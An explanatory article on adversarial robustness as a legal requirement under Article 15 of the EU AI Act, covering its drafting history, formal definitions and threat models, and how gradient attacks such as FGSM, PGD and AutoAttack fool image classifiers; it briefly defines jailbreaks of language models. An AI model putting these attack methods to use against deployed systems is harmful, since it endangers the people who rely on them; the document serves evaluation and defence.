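# Adversarial robustness as a measure of technical robustness and safety in AI governance

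## The robustness requirement in AI codes and law

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which an AI system keeps behaving correctly when someone deliberately manipulates its inputs. Machine learning researchers have worked on it since at least 2013, mostly as a technical problem. It now also matters to companies and their lawyers, because a European Union law will require the makers of certain AI systems to make them robust and protect them against attack. Someone has to decide what counts as evidence that they have done so.

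Suppose someone sticks a few patches of tape on a stop sign so that a car's camera-based sign recognition program reports a speed limit instead. A casual observer may mistake the tape for graffiti, which is why PANELFIT's *Resilience to attack and security*, a guide from an EU-funded project on data protection in research, treats protection against this sort of attack as so important.

The taped sign is an adversarial example, an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gives a wrong or unwanted output. Such inputs are a problem for regulators because ordinary testing does not reveal the weakness. The manufacturer may have run the program on thousands of photographs of clean signs and found that it got nearly all of them right. That figure can be accurate, but it does not measure how the program performs when someone chooses the input to cause a mistake. A regulator could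 accept the figure anyway, ask the manufacturer to describe its precautions, or require a test in which someone tries to fool the program. To require a test, the regulator would have to decide which alterations the tester may make, how hard the tester must try and how many failures are too many.

Understanding the legal texts requires a few definitions. A *model* is the trained mathematical function that turns an input into an output. A *system* is the whole product around it, including the camera, the software that crops the picture, the databases and the controls a person uses. A *classifier* is a model that assigns each input one label from a fixed set, as the sign reader does. A *metric* is a rule for turning test results into a number, such as the share of signs that get the right label. A *benchmark* is a fixed collection of test inputs or tasks with a metric for comparing models.

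### The Ethics Guidelines of 2019

The European robustness requirement began as non-binding ethical guidance. On 8 April 2019, the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel of advisers appointed by the European Commission, presented its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI. The summary in the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) lists seven requirements that a system should meet to be considered trustworthy. "Technical robustness and safety" is the second, and the others include human oversight, privacy, transparency and accountability.

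The group tied this requirement to the prevention of harm. Its definition, reproduced in full in PANELFIT's *Technical robustness and safety*, requires systems to "reliably behave as intended", including when their surroundings change or when people or other machines interact with them "in an adversarial manner".

The group then divided the requirement into four parts. Resilience to attack and security concerns people who exploit weaknesses in the system's training data, its model, or the underlying hardware and software, as with the taped stop sign. A fallback plan and general safety concerns what the system does when something goes wrong, which might be to switch from a statistical model to fixed rules or hand the decision to a human. Accuracy is the ability to make correct judgements, such as putting a sign in the right category. Reliability and reproducibility concern whether the system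 works properly across a range of inputs and situations, and whether it behaves the same way when someone repeats a test under the same conditions.

Anyone measuring the whole requirement has to assess these parts in different ways. Accuracy is already a number. A fallback plan is a design feature, which an inspector would look for and try out. Resilience to attack can be both inspected and measured, since an inspector can check for precautions and a tester can attack the system and count the failures.

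The guidelines set no numerical thresholds for any of this. Instead, the group offered a list of questions for developers to ask themselves. Organisations tried out a pilot version between June and December 2019, and the group published the final version, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, in July 2020. The pilot text in *Considerations in assessing trustworthy AI* takes the form "Did you…" and comes with a warning that completing the list is not evidence of legal compliance. A developer could answer every question about attacks truthfully and still not know how often a taped sign would fool the classifier. Leaving out thresholds was defensible, however, because the guidelines covered every kind of AI system, and no single figure could have suited both a recruitment tool and a car. The group said that users would have to tailor the list to their particular case.

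### From the White Paper to Article 15

In February 2020, the European Commission's White Paper on Artificial Intelligence set out a plan for legislation, proposing mandatory requirements for high-risk uses of AI. Under the heading "robustness and accuracy", it listed four things that a law might demand. Systems should be robust and accurate, or at least report their accuracy correctly; produce reproducible results; cope with errors and inconsistencies; and withstand both open attacks and subtler attempts to manipulate data or algorithms. As in the guidelines, resilience to attack was grouped with the handling of ordinary errors. The Commission also promised to specify the requirements further, to give "a clear benchmark" to everyone who had to comply.

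*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) traces the wording from document to document. It finds that the Commission's April 2021 draft of the AI Act was the first official text to treat accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity separately, and that the draft assigned resilience against attacks to cybersecurity. The final Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, kept that division and entered into force on 1 August 2024.

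The Act's robustness requirement is in Article 15. Paragraph 1, as given in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity from high-risk systems, whose performance on all three must also stay consistent over their whole lifecycle. The Act sets no numerical threshold for "appropriate".

Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, working with bodies such as metrology authorities, the public institutes responsible for reliable measurement. The Commission could fulfil this duty without adopting any particular test. Paragraph 3 is firmer but covers only accuracy. The provider, meaning the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, must declare the system's accuracy and the metrics for it in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must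 also give the level of robustness and cybersecurity at which the provider tested the system, though the article mentions metrics only for accuracy. A provider therefore has to report a number for how well the sign reader handles clean signs, but these provisions do not specify what form the report on taped signs should take.

Paragraph 4 covers unintended problems. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its environment, including those that arise from interactions with people and other systems. Backup or fail-safe plans are one permitted way to achieve this. Developers of systems that continue to learn after release must also remove or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs can return as inputs and skew later results.

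Paragraph 5 covers attack. Systems must withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. It then lists the weaknesses peculiar to AI that technical measures must address where appropriate:

- data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data;
- model poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with pre-trained components that go into the model;
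- adversarial examples, also under the name of model evasion;
- confidentiality attacks, which extract information about the model or its training data;
- "model flaws", a term that, as Nolte and colleagues remark, has no settled meaning in machine learning.

The binding text of an EU regulation names adversarial examples, which is rare for a concept from machine-learning research. This gives the case for measuring adversarial robustness a stronger legal basis than the guidelines did.

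### Robustness in research, cybersecurity in law

The word "robustness", though, does not appear in Article 15(5). Machine-learning researchers distinguish natural robustness, which is how well performance holds up under unintended changes, from adversarial robustness, which is how well it holds up under deliberate ones. Nolte and colleagues argue that the Act separates the two. In their reading, "robustness" in Article 15(4) corresponds to natural robustness, and adversarial robustness falls mainly under cybersecurity in Article 15(5).

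Whether a model's failure falls under paragraph 4 or paragraph 5 depends on whether someone intended it. For example, a hospital might replace its X-ray machine, and a diagnostic model trained on the old images might begin to miss tumours because the new ones look slightly different. Paragraph 4 covers that failure. If someone instead alters the images so that the model misses the same tumours, paragraph 5 applies, even though the patient suffers the same harm and the fault in the model may be the same.

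The best evidence for this reading is the list in paragraph 5, which includes adversarial examples among the things that cybersecurity measures must address. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the head of an EU law, support it only in part. They are not binding, but the EU's Court of Justice gives them considerable weight. Recital 75 describes technical robustness in terms of errors, faults, inconsistencies and unexpected situations and does not mention attackers, which fits the proposed division. Recital 27, which refers back to the 2019 guidelines, does not fit, because it includes resilience against attempts to alter a system's use or performance under technical robustness. Nolte and colleagues regard that wording as a remnant of the earlier drafts, and their history of the text makes this plausible, since the guidelines and the White Paper both used the same grouping. Nolte and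 colleagues offer their mapping as an explanatory aid, and no court has yet tested it.

The word "mainly" is also necessary, because cybersecurity in paragraph 5 covers more than adversarial robustness. A model that resists every altered image may still leak its training data. The category's boundary is also unclear for language models. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to produce what its developer has forbidden. Nolte and colleagues place jailbreaks closer to cybersecurity than to robustness, which seems right in substance. But the person who writes a jailbreak is often an ordinary customer with a valid account, who is hard to describe as an unauthorised third party.

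The division has practical effects, including on measurement. Article 15(2), the paragraph on benchmarks, names accuracy and robustness and then adds "any other relevant performance metrics", but it does not name cybersecurity. If adversarial robustness belongs to cybersecurity, the paragraph covers the property that researchers have worked hardest to quantify only through that closing phrase, which is broad enough to include it. Anyone who wants the Commission to promote benchmarks for adversarial robustness then has to rely on that phrase or persuade the Commission to read "robustness" in the wider sense that researchers use.

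Which paragraph applies also affects the kind of precaution that providers must take. Paragraph 4 requires technical and organisational measures, whereas paragraph 5 refers only to technical solutions. Staff training or a procedure for reporting suspicious inputs would clearly fall under paragraph 4's wording, but only doubtfully under paragraph 5's.

The AI Act accepts certificates under the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 as evidence of compliance with the cybersecurity part of Article 15, so far as they cover it. Nolte and colleagues see a conflict of definitions here, because the Cybersecurity Act defines a cyber threat more broadly, including accidents as well as attacks. An amendment of July 2026 opened another route. Under its text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), some high-risk systems count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if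 they satisfy conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, a general law on the security of digital products. A provider may therefore be able to meet the requirement that covers adversarial examples through ordinary product-security procedures. Whether anyone tests the model against attacks will depend on how assessors apply those conditions.

Article 15 applies to systems, while most research on adversarial robustness measures models. A car that checks its sign reader against a digital map might stop at a junction even if tape on the stop sign fools the classifier. Conversely, a system with a robust model can fail if an intruder can replace its camera feed. Nolte and colleagues read the Act as requiring providers to assess each component separately and then combine the results into a judgement on the whole system. They acknowledge that components depend on one another. This dependence makes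 the results hard to combine, because two safeguards that fail on the same input give little more protection than one. A model's robustness score is evidence about the system, but the strength of that evidence depends on everything else in the product.

Similar rules exist outside Europe. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted its AI Principles in 2019. Under the principle on robustness, security and safety, AI systems should function appropriately in normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, and other adverse conditions. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. NIST discussed robustness together with validity and reliability but put adversarial examples under security and resilience, a division similar to the one in the EU Act. Neither body set a level of robustness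 that systems must reach.

### Which systems, and from when

Article 15 applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. A system is high-risk if its use falls in an area listed in Annex III and it poses a significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. Lawyers often call these stand-alone systems, and they include systems that help decide university admissions or assess people's creditworthiness. A system is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside safety assessment under the EU laws in Annex I, which cover products such as medical devices and toys. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots.

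High-risk systems do not have to comply with Article 15 yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and a year later for those inside products. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the July 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these dates without changing the article's wording. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the high-risk systems in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products under Annex I. The law firm Cooley says the main reason for the first delay was that the harmonised standards were not ready. These are European standards that the EU cites in its Official Journal, and a company that follows one is presumed to comply with the law. Without them, providers would have had to show an "appropriate level" of robustness with no agreed account of what that meant.

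A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin must comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The amendment in the Future of Life Institute's edition allows the Commission to limit the application of Article 15, among other provisions, where product law already gives equal or better protection, and the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases. Machinery has moved to Section B of Annex I, which covers products to which most of the Act's high-risk rules do not apply directly.

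Motor vehicles have been in Section B since the Act's adoption. Article 15 therefore does not apply directly to the car in the taped stop sign example. The car's sign reader will have to meet the Act's robustness standard only to the extent that the Commission writes that standard into the technical rules for vehicles.

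## What adversarial robustness means

Whatever rules apply to the sign reader, testing it against attack requires first deciding what the attacker may change. Researchers treat an input as a point in space and the allowed changes as a region around it. They call the model robust at that point if its output is correct everywhere in the region.

### From one input to many

A digital picture is a list of numbers. Each pixel has three, for the strength of red, green and blue, and researchers usually rescale them to run from 0 to 1. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories such as cats and trucks, has pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, so each is a list of 3,072 numbers. Here x is that list and y is its correct label. A classifier f turns x into a label, f(x). The attacker adds a second list of the same length, δ (delta), and the classifier then labels x + δ.

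A rule called a norm gives the size of the change, which mathematicians write as ‖δ‖. The perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), is the largest size the test allows. A classifier is robust at x if

f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

or, in words, if no change within the budget makes the label wrong. Leaving the picture alone is also within the budget, so a classifier that mislabels the original cannot be robust there.

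A tester can also leave the budget open and look for the smallest change that does damage. The size of that change is the minimal adversarial distance:

r(x) = min { ‖δ‖ : f(x + δ) ≠ y }

The quantity r(x) is the size of the smallest change to the picture x that makes the classifier label it wrongly. It is zero when the classifier mislabels x itself. The classifier is robust at x exactly when r(x) is greater than ε.

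Both formulas concern a single picture. To describe the classifier as a whole, let D be the population of labelled inputs that it will have to deal with. Robust accuracy is then

RA(ε) = Pr [ f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ], with (x, y) drawn at random from D

which is the probability that a randomly drawn input keeps its correct label under the worst change the budget allows. In practice testers compute it as a share of a test set. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, used this measure for a public ranking of image classifiers. With a budget of zero, robust accuracy is the same thing as clean accuracy. It can only fall or stay level as the budget grows, because a larger budget includes every change that a smaller one allows.

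The average of r(x) over the test set is another common summary. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives it alongside a worst-case measure at a fixed budget. The average suits a legal requirement less well because a few images that are very hard to attack can raise it while many others remain easy to attack.

### Norms and budgets

Two norms dominate the research. The l∞ norm ("l-infinity") is the largest change to any single number in the list. The l2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If an attacker changes only two numbers, one by 0.03 and the other by 0.04, the change has an l∞ size of 0.04 and an l2 size of 0.05. The survey *A.I. Robustness* (Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues, 2022) also lists the l0 distance, which counts the altered numbers and equals 2 in this example.

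The most common budget for CIFAR-10 is an l∞ size of 8/255. Computers store colour as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and the attacker may move each value up or down by as many as eight steps, or about 3% of the full range. All 3,072 values in the image may change independently. People often cannot see the difference. Croce and colleagues use the same budget, along with 4/255 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, and an l2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. They took these figures from earlier researchers, who had set them low enough that the true label should not change.

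An l2 budget of 0.5 and an l∞ budget of 8/255 allow quite different attacks. Under the l2 budget, an attacker can change a single colour value by half its range, which the l∞ budget forbids. But shifting all 3,072 values by 8/255, as the l∞ budget allows, has an l2 size of about 1.74, more than three times the l2 budget. A claim that a model is "60% robust" is therefore meaningless unless it states the norm and the budget. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, includes both in its specification of robustness.

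### A worked example

For most models, finding the worst change is a hard search problem. For a linear classifier it takes one line of arithmetic. This kind of classifier multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and adds a constant b:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Suppose a positive score means "stop sign" and a negative score means "other sign". The margin is the score if the picture shows a stop sign and the negative of the score if it doesn't. A positive margin therefore means the label is correct, and its size is how far the score would have to move to change the label.

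An attacker with an l∞ budget of ε does the most damage by moving every input the full ε in whichever direction lowers the margin. Moving input number i by ε shifts the score by ε times the absolute value of its weight, |wᵢ|. The whole attack lowers the margin by

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

and no permitted change can lower it further. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this result to build one of the earliest fast attacks.

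In this example, the absolute weights add up to 6, and five test pictures have the margins below. A budget of 0.1 lowers every margin by up to 0.6, and a budget of 0.2 by up to 1.2. Dividing a positive margin by 6 gives the picture's minimal adversarial distance.

| Margin | Minimal adversarial distance | Label at ε = 0 | Worst case at ε = 0.1 | Worst case at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0 | wrong | wrong | wrong |
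| 0.3 | 0.05 | right | wrong | wrong |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | right | right | wrong |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | right | right | right |
| 2.4 | 0.40 | right | right | right |
| **Share right** | | **80%** | **60%** | **40%** |

Clean accuracy is 80%, and robust accuracy is 60% at the smaller budget and 40% at the larger one. Another classifier with the same sum of weights and a margin of 0.5 on all five pictures would have 100% clean accuracy but zero robust accuracy at ε = 0.1. A buyer who looked only at clean accuracy would choose it. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a real linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of ordinary images and 99% of images altered with an l∞ budget of 0.25.

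The sum of absolute weights also explains why tiny changes can have large effects. If a classifier for CIFAR-10 pictures has 3,072 weights of 0.01 each, moving one colour value by 8/255 shifts the score by only about 0.0003. An attacker who moves every value in the harmful direction shifts the score by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. With only twelve inputs of the same weight, the total would be less than 0.004. The l∞ size of the change is 8/255 in both cases, because that norm doesn't depend on how many values moved.

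Random noise of the same size changes the score far less. If a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down by 8/255, most of the shifts cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.017. A tester who added random noise to the pictures could easily conclude that the classifier was safe.

The formula for the margin does not hold exactly for modern image classifiers, which are neural networks with non-linear steps between layers of weighted sums. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that these networks still behave linearly enough for the same mechanism to work. Their evidence was the success of their attack, which treats the network as linear. Researchers still disagree about the full explanation. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) examines the set of all inputs that a network confidently assigns to a category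 such as "cat". For a standard CIFAR-10 network, this set spreads out in roughly 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, while natural pictures of a category vary in about 20. A set that fills nearly the whole space lies close to every picture, so a small change to a photograph of a dog can move it into the "cat" set. Across 18 networks, those whose sets spread out in fewer directions had higher robust accuracy, but this correlation does not rule out the linear explanation. In both explanations, the large number of input values in each image makes the attack easier.

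### The parts of a threat model

The norm and the budget describe what an attacker may change. A full threat model also covers the attacker's goals, knowledge and resources. Carlini and colleagues consider a robustness claim untestable without a threat model, because nobody could say which experiment would refute it.

**Goal.** Some attackers will accept any error, while others need a particular one. The author of a malicious program, for example, wants a virus scanner to label the program harmless. In the worked example, suppose that the pictures with margins of −0.3, 1.5 and 2.4 show stop signs and that the attacker only wants cars to miss stop signs. At ε = 0.2, the classifier already misses one of the three, and no permitted change can make it miss the other two. It gets 67% right against this attacker and 40% right against one who accepts any error.

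A system's measured robustness can depend heavily on how much the attacker knows about it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks, distinguishes white-box attackers, who know everything about the system, from black-box attackers, who know little or nothing about its interior and may only be able to submit inputs and read the outputs. Grey-box attackers fall in between. In experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, a network that had not been trained to resist attack misclassified 89.4% of altered digits when they used its own weights to make the alterations, and 40.9% when they used a second network that they had trained to resist attack.

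**Permitted changes.** For the classifier with 3,072 equal weights, an l∞ budget of 8/255 can shift the score by 0.96, but an l2 budget of 0.5 can shift it by only about 0.28. A picture with a margin of 0.5 is therefore robust under the l2 budget but not under the l∞ budget. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) plots robust accuracy against the budget instead of reporting one value, and finds that for non-linear classifiers the curves for different norms can differ in shape as well as height.

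An attacker may have limited resources, such as queries or computing time. *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense* (2021) reports results for a CIFAR-10 classifier with a clean accuracy of 88.51%. Under the Square attack, a black-box method that works by submitting queries, the classifier labelled 80.28% of pictures correctly at an l2 budget of 0.5. At the same budget, it labelled 73.66% correctly under AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that includes Square and three white-box methods.

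The last two figures differ because, for nearly seven pictures in every hundred, a harmful change existed but the Square attack missed it. The formula for robust accuracy covers every change within the budget, whether or not a given attacker could find it. The higher figure describes what the classifier withstood from one limited attacker, and it may be more relevant if real attackers have no better access. Carlini and colleagues nevertheless advise testers to assume that the attacker fully knows the defence, citing Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century rule of cryptography that a system must stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. A developer cannot count on keeping a design secret for the life of a product.

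An assessor cannot check the claim "this system is robust" without more detail. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) says a claim should identify the system or component, the behaviour it must maintain, the conditions, and the acceptance criterion, which is the measured level that counts as good enough.

### What adversarial robustness leaves out

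Natural robustness concerns changes that nobody intended, like the hospital's new X-ray machine. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) express the difference between natural and adversarial robustness in formulas. For natural robustness, they average accuracy over a set of corruptions such as fog, motion blur and image compression artefacts. Their benchmark, ImageNet-C, has 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity. For adversarial robustness, they use the worst-case accuracy under small changes tailored to the classifier.

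A system's average and worst-case performance can differ greatly. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but an attacker would search for it deliberately. A system that withstands the worst case within a budget also withstands any random change within that budget. But fog over a road alters many colour values by much more than 8/255, so high robust accuracy at that budget does not guarantee high accuracy in fog. Whether training against attacks also helps with natural changes has to be tested separately.

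Stability means that the output does not change, whether or not it was correct. A classifier that labels every picture "stop sign" is perfectly stable, but if a fifth of the test pictures show stop signs, its robust accuracy is only 20% at every perturbation budget. A stability test needs no correct labels, so an operator can run one on live data, but a good result may only show that the model makes its mistakes consistently.

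Accuracy differs from adversarial robustness because it measures how often a model's labels are correct when there is no attacker. Salvatore and colleagues report a standard CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 94.78% but a robust accuracy of 0% at an l∞ budget of 8/255, meaning that for every test picture, some nearly invisible change produced a wrong label.

Security is broader still, as the list of attacks in Article 15(5) shows. Vassilev and colleagues also include energy-latency attacks, in which someone submits inputs that make a model use too much time or power. If such an attack makes a sign reader give the correct label two seconds late, its robust accuracy is unchanged, but the delay may cause a crash.

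### Hard cases for the definition

The definition works as intended only if the region around each input covers the right changes. Ideally, it would include every change that preserves the true label and exclude every change that alters it, but no simple norm achieves this.

A small change to an input can alter its true label. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) turned a 3 from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, into a 5 by changing just 20 pixels. A classifier that still answers "3" is now wrong, but the formula for robust accuracy counts its answer as right because y is the label of the original picture. Tramèr and colleagues then tested a model that was mathematically guaranteed to keep the original label on 87% of test digits under any l∞ change of up to 0.4. They altered digits by hand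 within that limit, trying to change which digit people would see. The model agreed with human labellers on 12% of the altered digits. Its guarantee was valid, but where the true label had changed, it guaranteed a wrong answer.

That experiment shows that a higher budget does not automatically make a test stricter or better. It does not discredit the usual tests on photographs, because its budget was nearly thirteen times 8/255. Testers have to check with people that a budget preserves the label, and a budget that suits most pictures may be too large for one that was ambiguous from the start.

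One response is to change the definition. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, separate three definitions that researchers had been using interchangeably. An attack may count as successful when the new output differs from the old output, from the true label of the original input, or from the true label of the altered input. The three agree if the classifier labels the original input correctly and small changes never alter the true label. Otherwise they can give very different numbers. Diochnos and colleagues recommend comparing the output with the true label of the altered input, which correctly handles the 3 that became a 5. But someone must then supply the true label of every altered picture, and an attack program may try thousands for each original. Comparing with the original label needs only one label per picture, as *Sample Complexity of Robust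 Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) points out. This is a good reason to keep that usual definition when the allowed changes are small, as long as testers remember that it assumes the changes don't alter the true label.

The reverse problem is a large change that makes no difference to a person. A stop sign rotated by ten degrees is still plainly a stop sign, but many of its colour values change completely because white lettering now falls where there was red paint. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a photograph of a rose hip. Noise, motion blur and stronger colour each changed the photograph by an l∞ size of 240/255, almost the full range, but left the fruit recognisable. A fourth change of the same size turned it into a picture of something else. No l∞ budget can allow the three harmless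 changes and also exclude the fourth.

Tape or a sticker poses the same problem. It changes a small patch of the picture by a large amount, so it lies far outside an l∞ budget of 8/255. A perfect score at that budget would therefore give no assurance about the taped stop sign. Attackers use such changes. Tocchetti and colleagues cite a test in which stickers on the road surface fooled Tesla's Autopilot.

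Carlini and colleagues concede that robustness within a norm does not imply robustness to realistic attacks. They defend the norm-based test by arguing that a model that fails it will almost certainly fail realistic attacks too. This argument holds when the attacker can alter pixels directly, for instance by uploading a doctored file. It is weaker when the attacker can only put tape on a sign, because the tiny coordinated changes that defeat the model may be impossible to produce in a camera's image using tape.

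The definition can accommodate tape and rotation, because the region need not come from a norm. A tester can replace "every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε" with "every rotation of up to ten degrees" or "every pattern on a patch of this size", and robust accuracy keeps its meaning. It is difficult, however, to find a region that covers everything people would regard as harmless. Muthukumar and colleagues propose finding, for each picture, the directions that lead towards training pictures of other categories, and rating a change by how far it goes in the most dangerous of those directions. Their measure separates the rose hip examples, but it needs training pictures that represent the other categories well. Tramèr and colleagues prove that no such measure can be both perfect and easy to build. Anyone who had a distance that always matched human judgement could classify pictures perfectly by giving each new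 picture the label of its nearest labelled neighbour.

The definition is hardest to apply to text, because words can't change by tiny amounts as colour values can. Counting altered words is also a poor guide to meaning, since inserting "not" can reverse an instruction, while rewriting a whole paragraph can leave its meaning intact. Spammers exploit this when they reword a message to get past a filter. Carlini and colleagues make a similar point about malicious software, where the size of the change hardly matters as long as the altered program still does harm.

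For a spam filter, a tester can still keep the correct label and define the permitted changes as all rewordings that preserve the message, although people will disagree about borderline cases. A chatbot usually has no single correct output, so the tester also needs a person or program (a judge) to decide whether an attack succeeded.

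## Measuring robustness by attacking the model

For a linear classifier, a simple formula gives the worst change within the budget. No such formula exists for neural networks in general, so testers attack the model and count how many pictures keep their correct label. Most published robustness figures come from such tests, and many turned out too high.

### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

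Suppose a tester attacks a classifier on 100 pictures and finds a harmful change for 40 of them. Anyone can confirm those 40 results by feeding the altered pictures to the classifier, seeing the wrong labels and checking that the changes are within the budget. For each of the other 60, either no harmful change exists or the attack missed one. The true robust accuracy on these pictures is therefore at most 60%, and it could be zero.

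The tester can't prove that a model is robust by trying every permitted change, because there are too many. At an l∞ budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 picture can take up to 17 settings, from eight steps down to eight steps up. One picture can therefore have up to 17 to the power of 3,072 altered versions, a number with nearly 3,800 digits. Carlini and colleagues call adversarial robustness a negative goal, because the developer has to show that no attack works, while an attacker needs only one that does. Attacks can't supply a lower bound on a model's robustness, though for some models a mathematical proof can.

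A tester can tighten the upper bound by running several attacks and counting a picture as robust only if all of them fail on it. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran four attacks on one CIFAR-10 model. Its accuracy was 59.09%, 33.61%, 31.19% and 64.22% under the individual attacks, but 29.35% under all four combined, because the attacks succeeded on different pictures.

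### Gradient attacks

In most attacks on image classifiers, the attacker tries to raise the loss, a number that measures how wrong the classifier is. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. If p is 0.9, the loss is about 0.1, and if p is 0.1, it is about 2.3.

The gradient of the loss shows how to do that. It lists, for each colour value, the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. Developers already compute gradients to train networks, so an attacker who has the network can get this list with little computation.

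The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, uses the gradient once:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the original picture.
2. Keep only the sign of each entry, plus or minus.
3. Move every colour value by the full budget ε in the direction of its sign.

In symbols, the altered picture is

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

where ∇L is the gradient with respect to the picture. For the linear classifier in the earlier worked example, this is exactly the worst change. A network's gradient, however, describes only the immediate surroundings of the picture. By the time every value has moved by 8/255, the slope may point somewhere else, and the single long step may have missed a harmful change nearby.

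Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the long step with many short ones. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, describe the procedure as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient there and move every colour value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If any value has gone beyond the budget, bring it back to the nearest permitted value. This is the projection.
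4. Repeat, often dozens or hundreds of times, and check the label.

For an l∞ budget, each round computes

xᵢ₊₁ = Proj( xᵢ + α · sign(∇L(xᵢ, y)) )

For example, a colour value of 100 may end anywhere between 92 and 108 under a budget of eight levels. If the random start puts it at 105 and α is two levels, two upward moves take it to 107 and then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. As the other 3,071 values change, the sign of its gradient may flip, and the value then moves back down.

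PGD became the most popular test of robustness, but Croce and Hein found several ways it can fail. The tester has to choose the step size, and a poor choice can make the attack much weaker. The loss also tends to stop rising after a few rounds, so running 1,000 rounds is not good evidence of a thorough search.

The cross-entropy loss can cause a more serious failure. Suppose a developer multiplies all of a network's internal scores by 1,000. The highest score is still the highest, so every label stays the same. But the probability of the correct label now rounds to exactly 1, so the loss no longer changes when the picture does. The gradient is then zero and gives the attacker no direction to follow. Croce and Hein found that the gradients of one published CIFAR-10 model were almost all zeros. Its accuracy was 81.30% on clean pictures and 79.67% under an improved PGD attack with the cross-entropy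 loss, so it appeared almost immune. A set of different attacks reduced its accuracy to 40.22%.

### AutoAttack

That set of attacks was AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein designed to give reasonable results without tuning by the tester. Its four attacks run with fixed settings.

One is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. It begins with steps of twice the budget, halves them when progress stalls, and then resumes from the best point so far. The tester no longer has to guess the step size, but the attack still uses the cross-entropy loss.

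A second attack runs the same search with a loss that rescaling can't flatten. For a correctly labelled picture, the basic version of this loss is

−(z₁ − z₂) / (z₁ − z₃)

where z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the network's three highest scores. Scores of 10, 7 and 4 give −0.5, and so do scores of 10,000, 7,000 and 4,000. AutoAttack uses a variant that aims at a particular wrong label, and it tries the nine wrong labels with the highest scores.

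Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB) estimates the minimal adversarial distance by searching for the smallest change that alters the label. It uses gradients too, but it can work on some models that defeat PGD. The Square attack uses no gradients, so a defence that only spoils them doesn't stop it. It makes random changes and keeps the ones that help, using up to 5,000 queries per picture.

Each of the four attacks did badly on at least one model in Croce and Hein's tests. Compared with the strongest attack on the same model, the cross-entropy attack fell short by up to 89 percentage points, Square by up to 70, FAB by up to 59, and the rescaling-proof attack by no more than 12.

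Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that make no random choices. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, often by more than ten points. For the other model, the two figures differed by 0.03 points. Robust accuracy fell from 64.25% to zero for one classifier of handwritten digits. They recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and did not present it as the strongest possible attack.

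Researchers run it in different ways. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB and used a quarter of the test images, which gave accuracies about half a point higher than those on the public leaderboard. This difference matters little except when comparing models whose accuracies are similarly close.

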